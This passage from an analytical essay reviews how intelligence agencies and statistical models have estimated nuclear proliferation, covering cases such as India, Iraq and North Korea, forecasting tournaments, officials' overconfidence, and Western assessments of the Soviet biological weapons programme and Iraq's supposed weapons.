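Bollfrass finds that having more information did not make agencies' estimates of a state's intent more accurate. Indian politicians argued about the bomb in public, yet analysts still could not predict what India would do. In 1985 the BND had an unconfirmed report that India's leaders had ordered work on a thermonuclear weapon, and it misread the prime minister, who personally opposed nuclear armament. He had set up a committee to study the question, probably to put off the officials who wanted a bomb. Bollfrass could not see the raw intelligence each agency held, so he infers how much they knew from their resources and contacts, which makes his finding weaker than a direct comparison would be.

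This is hard to reconcile with Miller's account, in which analysts asked for more information in 1958 and then improved. Perhaps they had started with so little information that ordinary embassy reporting about politics in Stockholm or Bonn made a large difference. The agencies already had that kind of reporting on India, but they could not find out what Indian leaders had decided because the leaders had not yet made a decision.

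Treaties were more useful. Bollfrass describes three ways in which they can help:

- a state that signs is less likely to be planning a weapon, so analysts can look elsewhere;
- a state's objections to particular terms suggest which options it wants to keep;
- inspectors bring back information that spies would struggle to get.

Analysts learned from India's refusal to join the NPT that an Indian bomb was a real possibility, but not when to expect one. British and American analysts also used inspectors' reports on both countries as raw intelligence. Bollfrass says in the same article that, across a wider set of Cold War programmes, assessments tended to be more accurate where international inspections were stricter.

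Argentina, however, refused much the same commitments as India and built no nuclear weapons. Neither country joined the NPT during the study period, so these two cases can't show how much signing it should reassure analysts. The agencies made their worst error about India by trusting promises it did make.

Analysts also looked at a country's rivals. American and British analysts expected China's bomb to push India toward its own, which contributed to some of the exaggerated estimates of the 1960s. By the early 1970s the same reasoning led to underestimates, because analysts were waiting for a new Chinese or Pakistani threat and India tested without one.

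### A less favourable account of the American record

Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount are much more critical of the American estimates in *Misestimation* (2014). An earlier conference version, *Misunderestimation* (2006), examines 16 of the 25 states thought to have attempted nuclear weapons and concludes that the United States overestimated their programmes much more often than it underestimated them or got them right. It attributes the errors mainly to policy, and less to culture and organization. Koch reports in *Weapons grade* that by 2010 Montgomery had counted nine overestimates among 16 countries, including Libya, North Korea and Iran.

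North Korea was one of Montgomery's main examples of policy influencing intelligence estimates. In the 1990s, while Washington was negotiating, American agencies thought the country was on track to build a few plutonium bombs. In the early 2000s relations worsened, and the agencies began to warn that North Korea was also seeking a bomb through uranium enrichment, a warning Montgomery considered dubious. In November 2010, however, North Korea showed visiting American scientists a working centrifuge hall for enriching uranium. The agencies may still have exaggerated how far the work had got in 2002, but North Korea is now a poor example of policy leading agencies to report a threat that didn't exist.

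Montgomery and Mount disagree with Miller largely because they measure different things. They study states that are thought to have tried to build a weapon, so their sample excludes the 92 occasions in the 1960s when analysts correctly predicted restraint. They also ask how far along a programme was, while Miller asks whether the country wanted a weapon. An agency can be right about a country's intentions and badly wrong about its progress, as the British were in 1965 when they thought that India was keeping its options open and could have a weapon in 12 to 18 months.

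Montgomery's disagreement with Bollfrass is harder to explain. Both count errors about progress, but they find opposite tendencies. Bollfrass writes that British and American estimates were correct well over 90% of the time, and that since the 1960s agencies have underestimated programmes ten times as often as they have overestimated them. He gives no totals in the article, so it is hard to know how many of the correct estimates were easy judgments. One possible reason for the disagreement is that Montgomery counts countries and Bollfrass counts estimates. A single notorious exaggeration, such as the one about Iraq before the 2003 war, can decide a whole case in Montgomery's count but be one entry among many in Bollfrass's. The periods also differ, as Bollfrass studied the Cold War and most of Montgomery's examples of exaggeration are later.

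Miller counts 18 false alarms and 4 misses by analysts in the 1950s, then 8 false alarms and 13 misses in the 1960s. These figures don't support a constant tendency toward either kind of error.

Montgomery mainly recommends separating intelligence work from policy. This might have helped where officials wanted a particular answer, but it would have done little about India in 1974, because hardly anyone in Washington was asking about India's nuclear intentions.

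## Statistical models and forecasting tournaments on nuclear proliferation

Intelligence agencies judged countries one at a time. Political scientists have tried to do better by putting every country into one dataset and estimating which conditions tend to come before a weapons programme. Other researchers have asked people to answer nuclear questions with numerical probabilities and then scored the answers. Both methods produce explicit probabilities, so readers don't have to guess what an analyst meant by "possible". But with either method, there are still very few nuclear programmes to learn from.

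### How researchers build a model

Each row of the data describes one state in one year. Researchers record some facts about the state and what it was doing about nuclear weapons at the time. A few invented rows might look like this:

| State | Year | Military rival | Great-power ally | Heavy industry | In the NPT | Nuclear stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1971 | yes | no | yes | no | none |
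| A | 1972 | yes | no | yes | no | exploring |
| B | 1972 | no | yes | yes | yes | none |
| C | 1972 | yes | yes | no | no | none |

The stages in the last column mostly follow *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (Singh and Way, 2004), whose coding Miller used to score the American estimates. A state is *exploring* if its leaders have authorized a study of the option, or have linked nuclear research to the defence agencies that would run a weapons project. It is *pursuing* weapons if it goes further, for example with a cabinet-level decision or equipment that has no civilian use. It has *acquired* them once it explodes a device or has a working weapon. *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"* (Jo and Gartzke, 2006) uses only two stages, a production programme and possession, and treats a programme as, in practice, a precondition for possession.

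Singh and Way analyse these rows with a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a state takes a step this year, given that it has not taken it already. A common form is

$$h = h_0 \times e^{\,b_1x_1 + b_2x_2 + \dots}$$

where $h_0$ is the yearly chance for a state with none of the listed characteristics, each $x$ is a characteristic (1 if the state has a rival, 0 if not), and the data determine each $b$. The effect of a characteristic is to multiply the chance. Suppose, with invented numbers, that $h_0$ is 0.2% a year, that a rival multiplies it by five, and that a great-power ally halves it. A state with a rival and no ally then has a 1% chance of starting a programme this year, and about a 10% chance of starting one within ten years. Even a state with five times the ordinary risk would most likely do nothing for a decade.

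Some researchers get their probabilities from experts instead. *Utility of Social Modeling in Assessment of a State's Propensity* (Coles, Dalton and colleagues, 2011) describes the PNNL model, a Bayesian network, which is a diagram in which each factor changes the probabilities of the factors it points to. The two main branches are motivation (regional stability, ties to the rest of the world, neighbours' weapons) and capability (knowledge, materials, money), and the team later added international efforts against proliferation. Specialists at the laboratory supplied the probabilities. This is a sensible way to cope with scarce data, but the specialists already knew which countries had built bombs, so the model's success at reproducing the past is weaker evidence that it works.

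### Thousands of rows and about sixteen programmes

The PNNL team's data cover more than 150 countries from 1939 to 2000, which makes several thousand rows. But only ten countries have acquired nuclear weapons, and sixteen or seventeen pursued them by Bleek's count. *Misunderestimation* puts the number of states thought to have tried to acquire them at 25, so the total depends a good deal on what counts as an attempt.

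In a dataset with roughly 6,000 rows and 16 new programmes, a model that predicted "no new programme" for every row would be right 99.7% of the time, so accuracy is almost useless for judging a model. A common rule of thumb in statistics is to have about ten events per predictor, so 16 events would support only one or two of the dozens of predictors that researchers have proposed.

Researchers also disagree about how to code the data. A coder could date the start of India's weapons programme to 1964, 1972, 1980 or 1989, and the choice changes which threat appears to have caused the programme. China tested its first bomb in 1964, India fought Pakistan in 1971, and by 1980 Pakistan was working on a bomb of its own. With sixteen programmes in the data, redating one changes about 6% of the events used to fit the model.

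The end point is just as uncertain. Hymans writes in *When Does a State Become a "Nuclear Weapon State"?* (2010) that analysts traditionally used a state's first nuclear test, but many now use the point at which it accumulates a "significant quantity" of bomb material, roughly the amount needed for one weapon. For North Korea, these two dates may be more than a decade apart.

Some results don't depend on these choices. Miller's held up when he switched from Singh and Way's dates to Bleek's. But he counted right and wrong answers over ten-year periods, and a model that links a programme to the conditions of a particular year is much more sensitive to the date.

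### What the early models found

Singh and Way found that states were more likely to seek nuclear weapons if they were economically developed, lacked a great-power protector, had few ties to the world economy, and faced serious military threats, including long-running rivalries and frequent military disputes.

Jo and Gartzke (2007) distinguished starting a nuclear weapons programme from finishing one. Security concerns and technological capability helped explain which states started programmes. Security concerns also helped explain which states came to possess weapons, as did economic capability and domestic politics. NPT signatories were less likely to start a programme, but Jo and Gartzke did not think the treaty had deterred proliferation in the world as a whole.

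These results are plausible, and the two teams broadly agree about the roles of security threats and industrial capacity. The results are less helpful for predicting which country will seek nuclear weapons, because many states have had a dangerous neighbour and a steel industry, and most of them never tried to build a bomb.

The result on the treaty is also hard to interpret. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains that leaders choose whether to join, and those with no interest in nuclear weapons join gladly. The treaty's members could therefore be less likely to build weapons even if the treaty had no effect. A clean test would require assigning membership at random, which is impossible.

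Forecasters can still use membership despite this, since a sign can predict an outcome without causing it. Membership may have been informative in 1970, when many states were still deciding whether to join, but almost every country has now joined, so forecasters can no longer use it to tell most countries apart. Iraq, Libya and North Korea were all members while they worked on nuclear weapons.

The same question about cause and effect applies to foreign help. In *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, Brown and Kaplow (2014) examined the International Atomic Energy Agency's technical assistance projects since 1972 and found that countries that received help with the nuclear fuel cycle were more likely to seek weapons. Brown and Kaplow suggest that the help may have made a bomb cheaper and so more tempting. But a government that already wanted a bomb would also have had good reason to ask for such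 help.

Some null results may come from crude categories. Way and Weeks (2012) report in *Making it Personal* that earlier studies repeatedly found that a country's type of government had little or no effect on whether it pursued nuclear weapons. They separated dictatorships in which one person holds most of the power from other kinds, and found that these personal dictatorships were more likely to pursue weapons. The earlier studies may therefore have hidden a real difference by averaging over very different dictatorships. But everyone in the field already knew about Saddam Hussein, Muammar Gaddafi and the Kims, so it isn't surprising that adding a category that describes them improves a model's fit to past cases.

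### Montgomery and Sagan's objections, and the modellers' answer

Montgomery and Sagan are right that modellers rely on ambiguous dates and seldom test alternative dates, and Sagan's criticism of indirect measures is also fair. But mistakes in a published model are easier to find than mistakes in an analyst's private judgment. Sagan could find that one measure put Trinidad and Tobago above North Korea because the modellers had published their rule and anyone could apply it to any country.

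Modellers have responded mainly by testing their models more rigorously. In *Predicting Proliferation*, Kaplow and Gartzke (2016) accept that earlier studies concentrated on explaining programmes and did not try to predict them. A model with enough predictors can closely fit sixteen past programmes by picking up coincidences particular to those countries, which won't help it predict the seventeenth. A better test is to build the model on some of the cases and check how well it predicts the rest.

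The most thorough of these checks, Bell's *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (2016), covers 31 variables that earlier researchers had considered significant. Some would be expected to appear significant by luck. If 31 variables were unrelated to proliferation and to one another, testing each at the usual 5% level would give about an 80% chance that at least one would appear significant.

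Bell used three techniques:

- *Extreme bounds analysis* estimates a variable's effect over and over, each time alongside a different set of other variables, to see whether the effect persists.
- *Cross-validation* hides part of the data, fits the model to the remainder, and checks its predictions against the hidden part.
- A *random forest* combines many decision trees, each grown from a random part of the data, and can pick up combinations that a simple formula would miss (for example, that a rival matters only to states without an ally).

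Some variables did better than others, but most did not strongly explain past proliferation, and even more failed to improve predictions. Bell concludes that this literature's findings are more tentative than scholars usually think.

Bell's result undermines confidence in any one list of causes, and especially in a forecast that depends on a single variable from such a list. I don't think it shows that rivalry or alliances are unimportant, because with so few programmes, a variable with a real but moderate effect could easily fail these tests.

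### Why cross-validation is hard with so few events

Cross-validation works well with thousands of events. With sixteen, splitting the data into five parts leaves about three programmes in each. A model that identifies two of three has found 67%, and one more hit or miss would change that to 100% or 33%. Repeating the split in different ways gives a steadier average, but it uses the same sixteen programmes every time.

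Test results also depend on how the researcher splits the data. A state's row for 1973 usually looks almost the same as its row for 1974, so if one is used to fit the model and the other to test it, the test can make the model look more accurate than it is. Holding out whole countries for testing avoids this, but it doesn't help much with pairs such as Argentina and Brazil, where one country's decision may depend on the other's.

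There is statistical evidence that states' decisions to pursue weapons depend on one another. In *State Compliance and the Track Record of International Security Institutions* (2022), Kaplow examined weapons programmes from 1968 to 2010 and found that members of the nonproliferation regime were more likely to pursue weapons when there had been more violations recently. So a model that treats each state's decision as independent would probably understate the chance of several programmes starting close together.

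The most realistic test of a forecasting model is to fit it to earlier years and predict later ones. Random splits let a model use data from the 1990s to predict the 1960s, which no forecaster could have done. The PNNL back-casts are an even easier test, because the team predicted a state's status in a given year from that same year's data. A real forecast for 2035 would also have to predict which states will be rivals that year.

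Kaplow (2024), in *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation*, tests whether the causes of proliferation have changed over time. He builds models on a limited span of years, tests them on data from other periods, then moves the span forward and repeats. If the causes had stayed the same, a model built on one period should predict about as well in another. He finds that the underlying dynamics have changed. He had reasons to suspect this, since nuclear technology has become easier to obtain, the strategic environment has shifted, and the treaty regime did not exist when the nuclear age began.

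Modellers therefore have to choose between using all the data, some of which reflects conditions that no longer exist, and using only recent data, which includes hardly any events. Sixteen programmes over sixty years is an average of about five every twenty years.

Kaplow and Gartzke narrow the question to "triggers", the conditions under which a state with latent nuclear capacity is most likely to move to a full weapons effort. Leaving out countries that could not build a bomb seems sensible, because the base rate of weapons programmes is much higher among the rest. The number of programmes stays just as small, but the model no longer gets credit for predicting that countries without the capacity to build a bomb will not build one.

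### The 2022 tournament

Human forecasters can use information that isn't in any dataset. The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 experts in various fields and 89 "superforecasters", people with an exceptional record in earlier forecasting competitions. They worked in teams, wrote down their reasons, tried to persuade one another and could revise their forecasts.

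One question asked whether a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people in a single event. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Do XPT Forecasts Tell Us About Nuclear Risk?* gives the median answers, along with those from a separate survey of college graduates:

| Group | Number answering | By end of 2024 | By end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 37 | 1.5% | 4% |
| Nuclear experts | 4 | 2% | 4.5% |
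| Experts in other fields | 12 | 2.1% | 6% |
| General existential-risk experts | 5 | 3.3% | 9% |
| Public survey | 480 | 2% | 7% |

The 2024 question resolved as "no" because nobody used a nuclear weapon by the end of that year. The median probability of no use was 98.5% among superforecasters and 96.7% among existential-risk experts, which gives Brier scores of 0.0002 and 0.0011. Both scores are excellent, and the gap between them is practically meaningless. The outcome was only 1.02 times as likely under the superforecasters' median as under the experts'.

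The 2030 question won't help much either in judging which forecast is better. If it also resolves "no", the result will favour 4% over 9% by a factor of about 1.05. At the yearly rates those two forecasts imply, it would take about 450 years without a nuclear attack to favour the lower one by twenty to one, while a single attack would favour the higher one by more than two to one. Any tournament would have this difficulty scoring forecasts of such rare events.

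The written reasons are more informative than the scores. Teams disagreed about the base rate of hostile nuclear use. Some counted one or two uses in 77 years, depending on whether they treated Hiroshima and Nagasaki separately. Others excluded the Second World War as exceptional and counted none. One use in 77 years, projected forward at a constant rate, gives about a 10% chance by the end of 2030. The existential-risk experts' forecast of 9% is close to that. The superforecasters' forecast was only 4%, so they must have thought that 1945 was a poor guide to the present.

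Some forecasters who started from a count of zero events used the "rule of three", which approximates the 95% upper bound on an event's probability by dividing 3 by the number of trials without one. For 77 years without an event, the bound is roughly 4% a year, and a forecaster still has to decide how far below it to set the estimate. One team noted that the choice of base rate could change the answer by a factor of ten or more.

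They also disagreed about whether 2022 was an unusually dangerous time. The war in Ukraine had started in February, and Russian use of a nuclear weapon was the scenario they mentioned most often. Some thought that others were giving too much weight to recent news. The superforecasters' medians imply a risk of about 0.7% a year until the end of 2024 and about 0.4% a year afterwards, so as a group they seem to have expected some extra danger at first. (This subtracts one median from another, which is only approximately legitimate.)

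These questions are about the use of nuclear weapons, the last stage, whereas proliferation models predict an earlier one. The tournament also included questions on how many countries would have nuclear warheads and how many warheads there would be. Superforecasters expected more proliferation than the experts did, giving higher numbers on these questions, although they gave lower probabilities of nuclear use.

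The differences were small, though, and only four nuclear experts answered the question about use, so one person could move their median noticeably. The groups were much further apart on the most extreme outcomes. Superforecasters gave a median 4% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, and the 13 nuclear experts gave 8%. For human extinction (or a population below 5,000), the figures were 0.074% and 0.55%. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests the wider gap on extinction may reflect disagreement about nuclear winter (the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause) more than about the chance of war.

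### Overconfidence among national security officials

Most people who make decisions about proliferation are neither superforecasters nor statisticians. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, tested 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners. They were students at four military colleges in Canada, Norway, the United States and the NATO system, and in most classes more than 90% of students took part. Each participant estimated the chances that 30 to 40 statements were true, such as the claim that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Together they made 63,130 judgments between 2015 and 2023.

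The officials were extremely overconfident. Statements they considered 90% likely were true about 57% of the time, and statements they considered 10% likely were true 32% of the time. When they claimed complete certainty, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, and 68% of them did worse than the 0.250 they would have got by answering 50% to everything.

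Overconfidence hurt the officials' scores more than ignorance did. They could tell more likely statements from less likely ones, but their excessive certainty cancelled out the benefit. Friedman calculates that 96% of them would have improved their scores by making every judgment less certain. The officials were about as overconfident as a group of 775 online respondents who took one of the same surveys. Statements that the officials rated 95% likely were true 62% of the time, compared with 85% for participants in the Good Judgment Project, an earlier public forecasting tournament.

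The officials also leaned toward saying yes. Friedman gave some of them one version of a question and others its opposite, for instance whether Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, or ISIS more than Boko Haram. The average answers to the two versions should add up to about 100%. Across 280 questions they added up to 110%, and the total exceeded 100% for 244 of them. Asking officials whether a country is building a bomb may therefore raise the probability they assign to it. The many false alarms in the American estimates of 1957 and 1958 are consistent with this bias.

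Friedman recommends weighing several possible explanations together. An analyst looking at Argentina's secret enrichment plant, for example, would divide 100% probability among a bomb, fuel for ships and an attempt to escape American control of nuclear trade. This makes it harder to overrate the bomb, because raising its probability means lowering that of another explanation.

A very short lesson also helped. Before the survey, a randomly chosen group spent about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident, with a graph as evidence. Their average score was 0.274, compared with 0.291 for officials who did not get the lesson, and nearly all of the gain came from greater caution. A score of 0.274 is still worse than answering 50% every time. Each official took only one survey, so nobody knows how long the effect lasts.

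I think Friedman's figures are a much better guide to what officials say in meetings than to finished estimates of proliferation. The officials were giving quick answers, mostly about present facts, and only about 2,500 of the judgments concerned the future. Those were even more overconfident, though Friedman can't rule out that the questions were harder. Answering in words made little difference, since statements that officials called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time. By contrast, Friedman cites a study by David Mandel and Alan Barnes of 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts, which found *underconfidence*, and the American proliferation estimates of the 1960s were well calibrated at 75%. Those analysts were specialists who had time, colleagues and reviewers.

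His practical advice also needs adjusting for rare events. He suggests that people who think something unlikely should treat its chances as closer to 40% than to 10%. That suits surveys in which many of the statements are true, as about half had to be in the paired questions. But if one state in 100 starts a weapons programme, giving every state a 10% chance yields a Brier score of 0.018, giving every state 40% yields 0.162, and giving every state the base rate of 1% yields 0.0099. A cautious forecaster of proliferation should move toward the base rate, which is far below 50%.

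### Which state, and when

A model can supply that base rate, adjusted for a country's circumstances. It is less useful for predicting dates, because most of its predictors change slowly. From 1964 to 1989, India had serious rivals and a growing industry, while its government started, stopped and restarted work on nuclear explosives. A model built on those predictors would have assigned India a fairly high probability every year, with little indication of which years were most worrying.

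Human forecasters can react to a change of government or a cabinet debate, so it makes sense for them to start with a model's estimate and adjust it. Suppose a model gives a state a 1% chance of proliferating. If forecasters then predict that it will, and their prediction is as informative as those American analysts made in the 1960s, which had a likelihood ratio of nearly ten to one, the chance rises to about 9%. The true figure is probably lower, because the analysts and the model both considered the state's rivals and industry, so this calculation counts some of the same evidence twice.

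The uses of such a number depend on how much harm an error would do. In an early description of *Predicting Proliferation*, Gartzke (2015) hoped that an accurate model would support intelligence collection, the interception of nuclear trade, and even credible military action. A model much better than Bell's results would lead one to expect might put 13 of the 16 programmes among the riskiest 5% of the 6,000 rows. It would then flag 300 rows, 287 of them false alarms. That would still be a very good way to decide where to send more intelligence collectors, since a needless investigation does little harm, but it would be a terrible basis for an air strike.

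## Soviet biological weapons and Iraq: two opposite intelligence errors

A nuclear weapons programme needs reactors or enrichment plants, which are large and hard to hide. A biological weapons programme can use the same laboratories, equipment and trained staff as a vaccine factory, so an outsider may see all of it and still not know what it is for. Western intelligence agencies have made opposite mistakes with such ambiguous evidence. In the 1970s and 1980s they underestimated a very large Soviet biological weapons programme, and in 2002 American agencies reported active weapons programmes in Iraq that did not exist.

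### Soviet weapons work under civilian cover

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. It permits defensive work, such as vaccine research, so a laboratory that studies plague can be legal or illegal depending on what its directors want the results for. The convention has no system of inspections.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention while starting a massive expansion of a weapons programme that dated from the 1920s, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*. Five military sites did some of the work, and Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia* counts nearly 50 more institutes and plants that operated under cover of the Academy of Sciences, the ministries of health and agriculture, and a supposedly civilian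 pharmaceutical complex called Biopreparat. Some of Biopreparat's sites did legitimate work, which made the cover more convincing.

American intelligence had little information about Soviet biological weapons even before the treaty. Times Higher Education's *Will plague and pox be the weapons of choice in future?* describes a 1965 CIA study of a suspected test site on Vozrozhdeniye, an Aral Sea island that an American spy plane had flown over in 1959. The CIA suggested that there might be no offensive programme. People seemed to be living on another island downwind, an odd place to house them if the Soviets were releasing germs nearby, and the agency had much less information about Soviet biological weapons than about nuclear and chemical ones. But the CIA admitted in the same study that it knew almost nothing about Vozrozhdeniye, so the shortage of reports was weak evidence either way.

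After the Biological Weapons Convention was signed in 1972, Western governments looked even less hard for Soviet biological weapons. In the Frontline interview *Dr. Christopher Davis*, Davis, a former member of Britain's Defence Intelligence Staff, blames complacency about the treaty and a myth that the United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969 because they didn't work. People who believed the myth concluded that the Soviets wouldn't bother with them either.

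Soviet leaders may have misjudged the United States in turn. According to the Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), one history suggests that American intelligence spread false stories about a secret American programme and that communist leaders believed them. These stories don't appear in the Politburo papers now available, so it is hard to say how much they mattered.

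### The argument over Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979, an anthrax outbreak killed at least 68 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city closed to foreigners. Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, collected the American documents on it, so readers can follow the agencies' opinion almost month by month.

The first reports came that October from Soviet émigrés. The CIA considered an accident at a suspected biological warfare institute one possible explanation but thought the evidence insufficient, and the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) was equally cautious. Analysts then went back to satellite pictures and intercepted signals from the spring. They found roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19, and signs that the Soviet defence minister had visited the city.

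By March 1980 the agencies had become much more confident. The Weapon and Space Systems Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* found a "high probability" that the Soviets still had an active biological warfare programme at the site. The committee relied on the quarantine, the severity of the outbreak and the official silence, which was unusual because the Soviet authorities normally announced natural epidemics. It considered other explanations, including a badly run vaccine programme, but thought none of them fitted. In a partial dissent, the State Department accepted that the accident involved biological warfare stocks but saw too little evidence that the site was currently producing any. An army summary from October 1981 also called an active programme at Sverdlovsk only "possible".

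The Soviet government blamed the outbreak on contaminated meat. American analysts believed that the first victims had inhaled spores and that later ones had eaten meat from infected cattle, because people went on dying for nearly two months. The CIA asked Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had long supported a ban on biological weapons, to review the evidence. He saw no evidence of the intestinal anthrax that infected meat would cause, which made him doubt the sources, mostly second-hand reports from Soviet doctors. An American professor who was living in Sverdlovsk at the time had noticed nothing unusual. Other scientists pointed out that an accidental release could have come from defensive research, which the treaty allowed.

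Sceptics in the 1980s had another good reason to doubt the agencies. In 1982 the agencies concluded that the Soviet Union had supplied toxins, known as "yellow rain", for use in Southeast Asia, but investigators never substantiated that charge. In 1989 Meselson told a Senate hearing that the evidence on Sverdlovsk supported the Soviet explanation.

Boris Yeltsin, who had been the region's Communist Party chief in 1979, told President George H. W. Bush in February 1992 that an accident at a military biological site had caused the outbreak. Meselson took a team to the city that June. Meselson and colleagues (1994) reported in *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow zone running south from the military facility. Livestock had died farther along the same line. The wind had blown in that direction shortly before the outbreak, and contaminated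 meat would not have caused cases to line up with it.

The agencies had been right about the cause, but they had not needed infected meat to explain the long series of deaths. Old studies that researchers rediscovered in the 1990s indicated that people can fall ill weeks after inhaling anthrax spores. But no one could tell from the map what the laboratory was for. Meselson thought the release was small enough to have come from defensive research, while American weapons experts thought it must have been far larger.

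### What the defectors revealed

British and American intelligence agencies were right that the Soviet programme existed, but they underestimated it. They did not know how big it was or what sort of war it was for. Davis says that by the mid-to-late 1980s British intelligence firmly believed the Soviet Union had a substantial secret offensive programme. In a public 1986 report, the DIA said that Soviet efforts were too large for any peaceful purpose.

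Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and supplied much of the missing information. Hoffman (2010), in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990*, says that Pasechnik described a huge organization developing genetically engineered pathogens. Davis already knew "quite a lot of the bones" of the programme, but he was alarmed to hear from Pasechnik that part of it was strategic, meaning that it could decide a war by attacking an enemy's population. A second defector, Biopreparat's deputy director Kanatjan Alibekov (later Ken Alibek), followed in 1992.

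Soviet officials hid the programme from one another as well as from foreigners. In January 1990 the foreign ministry proposed telling the West a little more about Sverdlovsk, but backed down when the defence minister objected. After the American and British ambassadors protested in May, the Politburo member responsible for military industry sent Mikhail Gorbachev a summary of the programme. Hoffman calls the summary very selective, so a spy who read Gorbachev's mail would have been misled.

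American and British experts visited four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. At one, Davis asked why a steel door inside a test chamber was covered in dents, and his hosts said that workmen had hammered it to make it fit. At another, the staff said their research on how airborne particles travel was for tracking pollution, which it could have been. The visitors left more suspicious. But they had already heard Pasechnik's account, and someone who hadn't might have found the pollution explanation reasonable.

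### Iraq's nuclear programme before and after 1991

The WMD Commission (2005), which President George W. Bush appointed to investigate the intelligence on Iraq, told him that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgments about its weapons. They had previously made the opposite error. The WMD Commission's *Case Study* describes how their view of Iraq's nuclear programme changed:

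| Date | What the agencies judged | What they had to go on |
|---|---|---|
| November 1990 | Iraq was unlikely to have a weapon until the late 1990s | They had not detected a formal, coordinated programme |
| 1994 | Iraq was determined to rebuild its programme secretly but had not begun | Iraq kept deceiving inspectors |
| October 1997 | Iraq would need five to seven years to make bomb material | They had no firm evidence of a restart |
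| December 2000 | Iraq had not taken major steps | Inspectors had been gone for two years, and still no firm evidence |
| October 2002 | Iraq had restarted its programme and would probably have a weapon within the decade | Aluminium tubes, other dual-use purchases, regrouped scientists, activity at suspect sites |

The first judgment was badly wrong. After the 1991 Gulf War, the agencies discovered that Iraq had been pursuing several ways of enriching uranium and had been much closer to a bomb than almost anyone had expected. The National Intelligence Council, which oversees the estimates, later said that analysts in 2002 worried about "a surprise similar to the one in 1991". The agencies overcorrected after missing Iraq's programme, as they had with India after its 1974 test.

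The 1997 judgment was already difficult to test because analysts couldn't say whether the five to seven years had begun. The evidence would have looked the same whether Iraq was nearly finished or had not started.

The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country for weapons after the 2003 invasion, concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and that its ability to restart it had decayed ever since. Yet Iraq had hidden documents and equipment from inspectors, and it did not disclose the programme more fully until 1995, after Hussein Kamil, the official who had ordered the concealment, defected. The analysts were right that Iraq was hiding something, but until 1995 it was hiding the remains of a programme it had already ended.

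### The aluminium tubes

In March 2001 American agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. The CIA concluded the tubes were most likely for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. Iraq said they were for rockets.

All the agencies agreed that the tubes *could* serve in centrifuges, and many analysts at the CIA and DIA treated this agreement as evidence that Iraq was restarting its programme. The features that seemed to point to a nuclear use had ordinary explanations:

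| Feature | Why it looked nuclear | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Alloy | The CIA and DIA associated it with centrifuges | Fourteen other countries had used it in rockets, and Iraq had declared in 1996 that it did too |
| Dimensions | Army analysts thought the walls too thick for rockets | They exactly matched those of Iraq's existing 81-millimetre rocket |
| Price, up to $17.50 each | Iraq seemed willing to pay a lot | An American manufacturer quoted $19.27, without the strict specifications |
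| Strict specifications | They seemed excessive for rockets | Iraqi engineers were trying to make inaccurate rockets more accurate |

The Department of Energy, which had the government's main nuclear experts, argued that the tubes were poorly suited to centrifuges and were more likely meant for rockets. Iraq had sought enough tubes for over 100,000 centrifuges, far more than any country secretly seeking a bomb had operated. The State Department's intelligence bureau and the International Atomic Energy Agency agreed with the Department of Energy.

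The CIA drew confidence instead from the Army's National Ground Intelligence Center, the official experts on conventional weapons, which thought the tubes were highly unlikely to be for rockets. The center's two main rocket analysts later said they had not known the dimensions of Iraq's existing rocket, although the Department of Energy had published them in August 2001. A CIA officer suggested getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but the agency refused in September 2002 because it had already decided that the tubes were for centrifuges.

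When Iraq said that the tubes were for rockets, the CIA called this a cover story. Iraq could have given that answer to hide a centrifuge program, but it would also have given it if the tubes really were for rockets.

The dissent was also narrow. The Department of Energy rejected the tubes as evidence but still agreed that Iraq was restarting its nuclear programme. It relied on other purchases, the regrouping of scientists, activity at suspect sites and reports that Iraq was seeking uranium in Africa, some of which turned out to rest on forged documents. Only the State Department's bureau disagreed with the conclusion, and even it accepted that Iraq might be making a limited effort. Since the Department of Energy kept the conclusion after rejecting what its colleagues called "compelling evidence", the conclusion probably depended little on the tubes.

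The Iraq Survey Group concluded that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes and found no sign of a centrifuge designed around them. It also found evidence that didn't fit this explanation, including that shortly before the war Iraq had accepted lower-quality local tubes for the same rockets while still trying to buy better ones abroad. The group attributed this largely to bureaucratic inefficiency and engineers' fear of their superiors, which would have been hard for analysts in Washington to guess.

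### The mobile laboratories

The October 2002 estimate also held that Iraq had mobile plants for making biological weapons. Almost all the information about them came from one man, code-named Curveball, who had invented it. The claim was especially hard to disprove because inspectors who searched a building and found nothing could not rule out that a plant had been there and moved.

The Commission blames several groups for this error. The Defense Department officials who collected Curveball's reports did not vet him properly. CIA analysts gave the reports too much weight because they matched what the analysts already believed. Serious doubts about Curveball emerged inside the agencies after the estimate, but intelligence leaders did not pass them on to Secretary of State Colin Powell, who was trying to remove questionable material from his speech to the United Nations Security Council.

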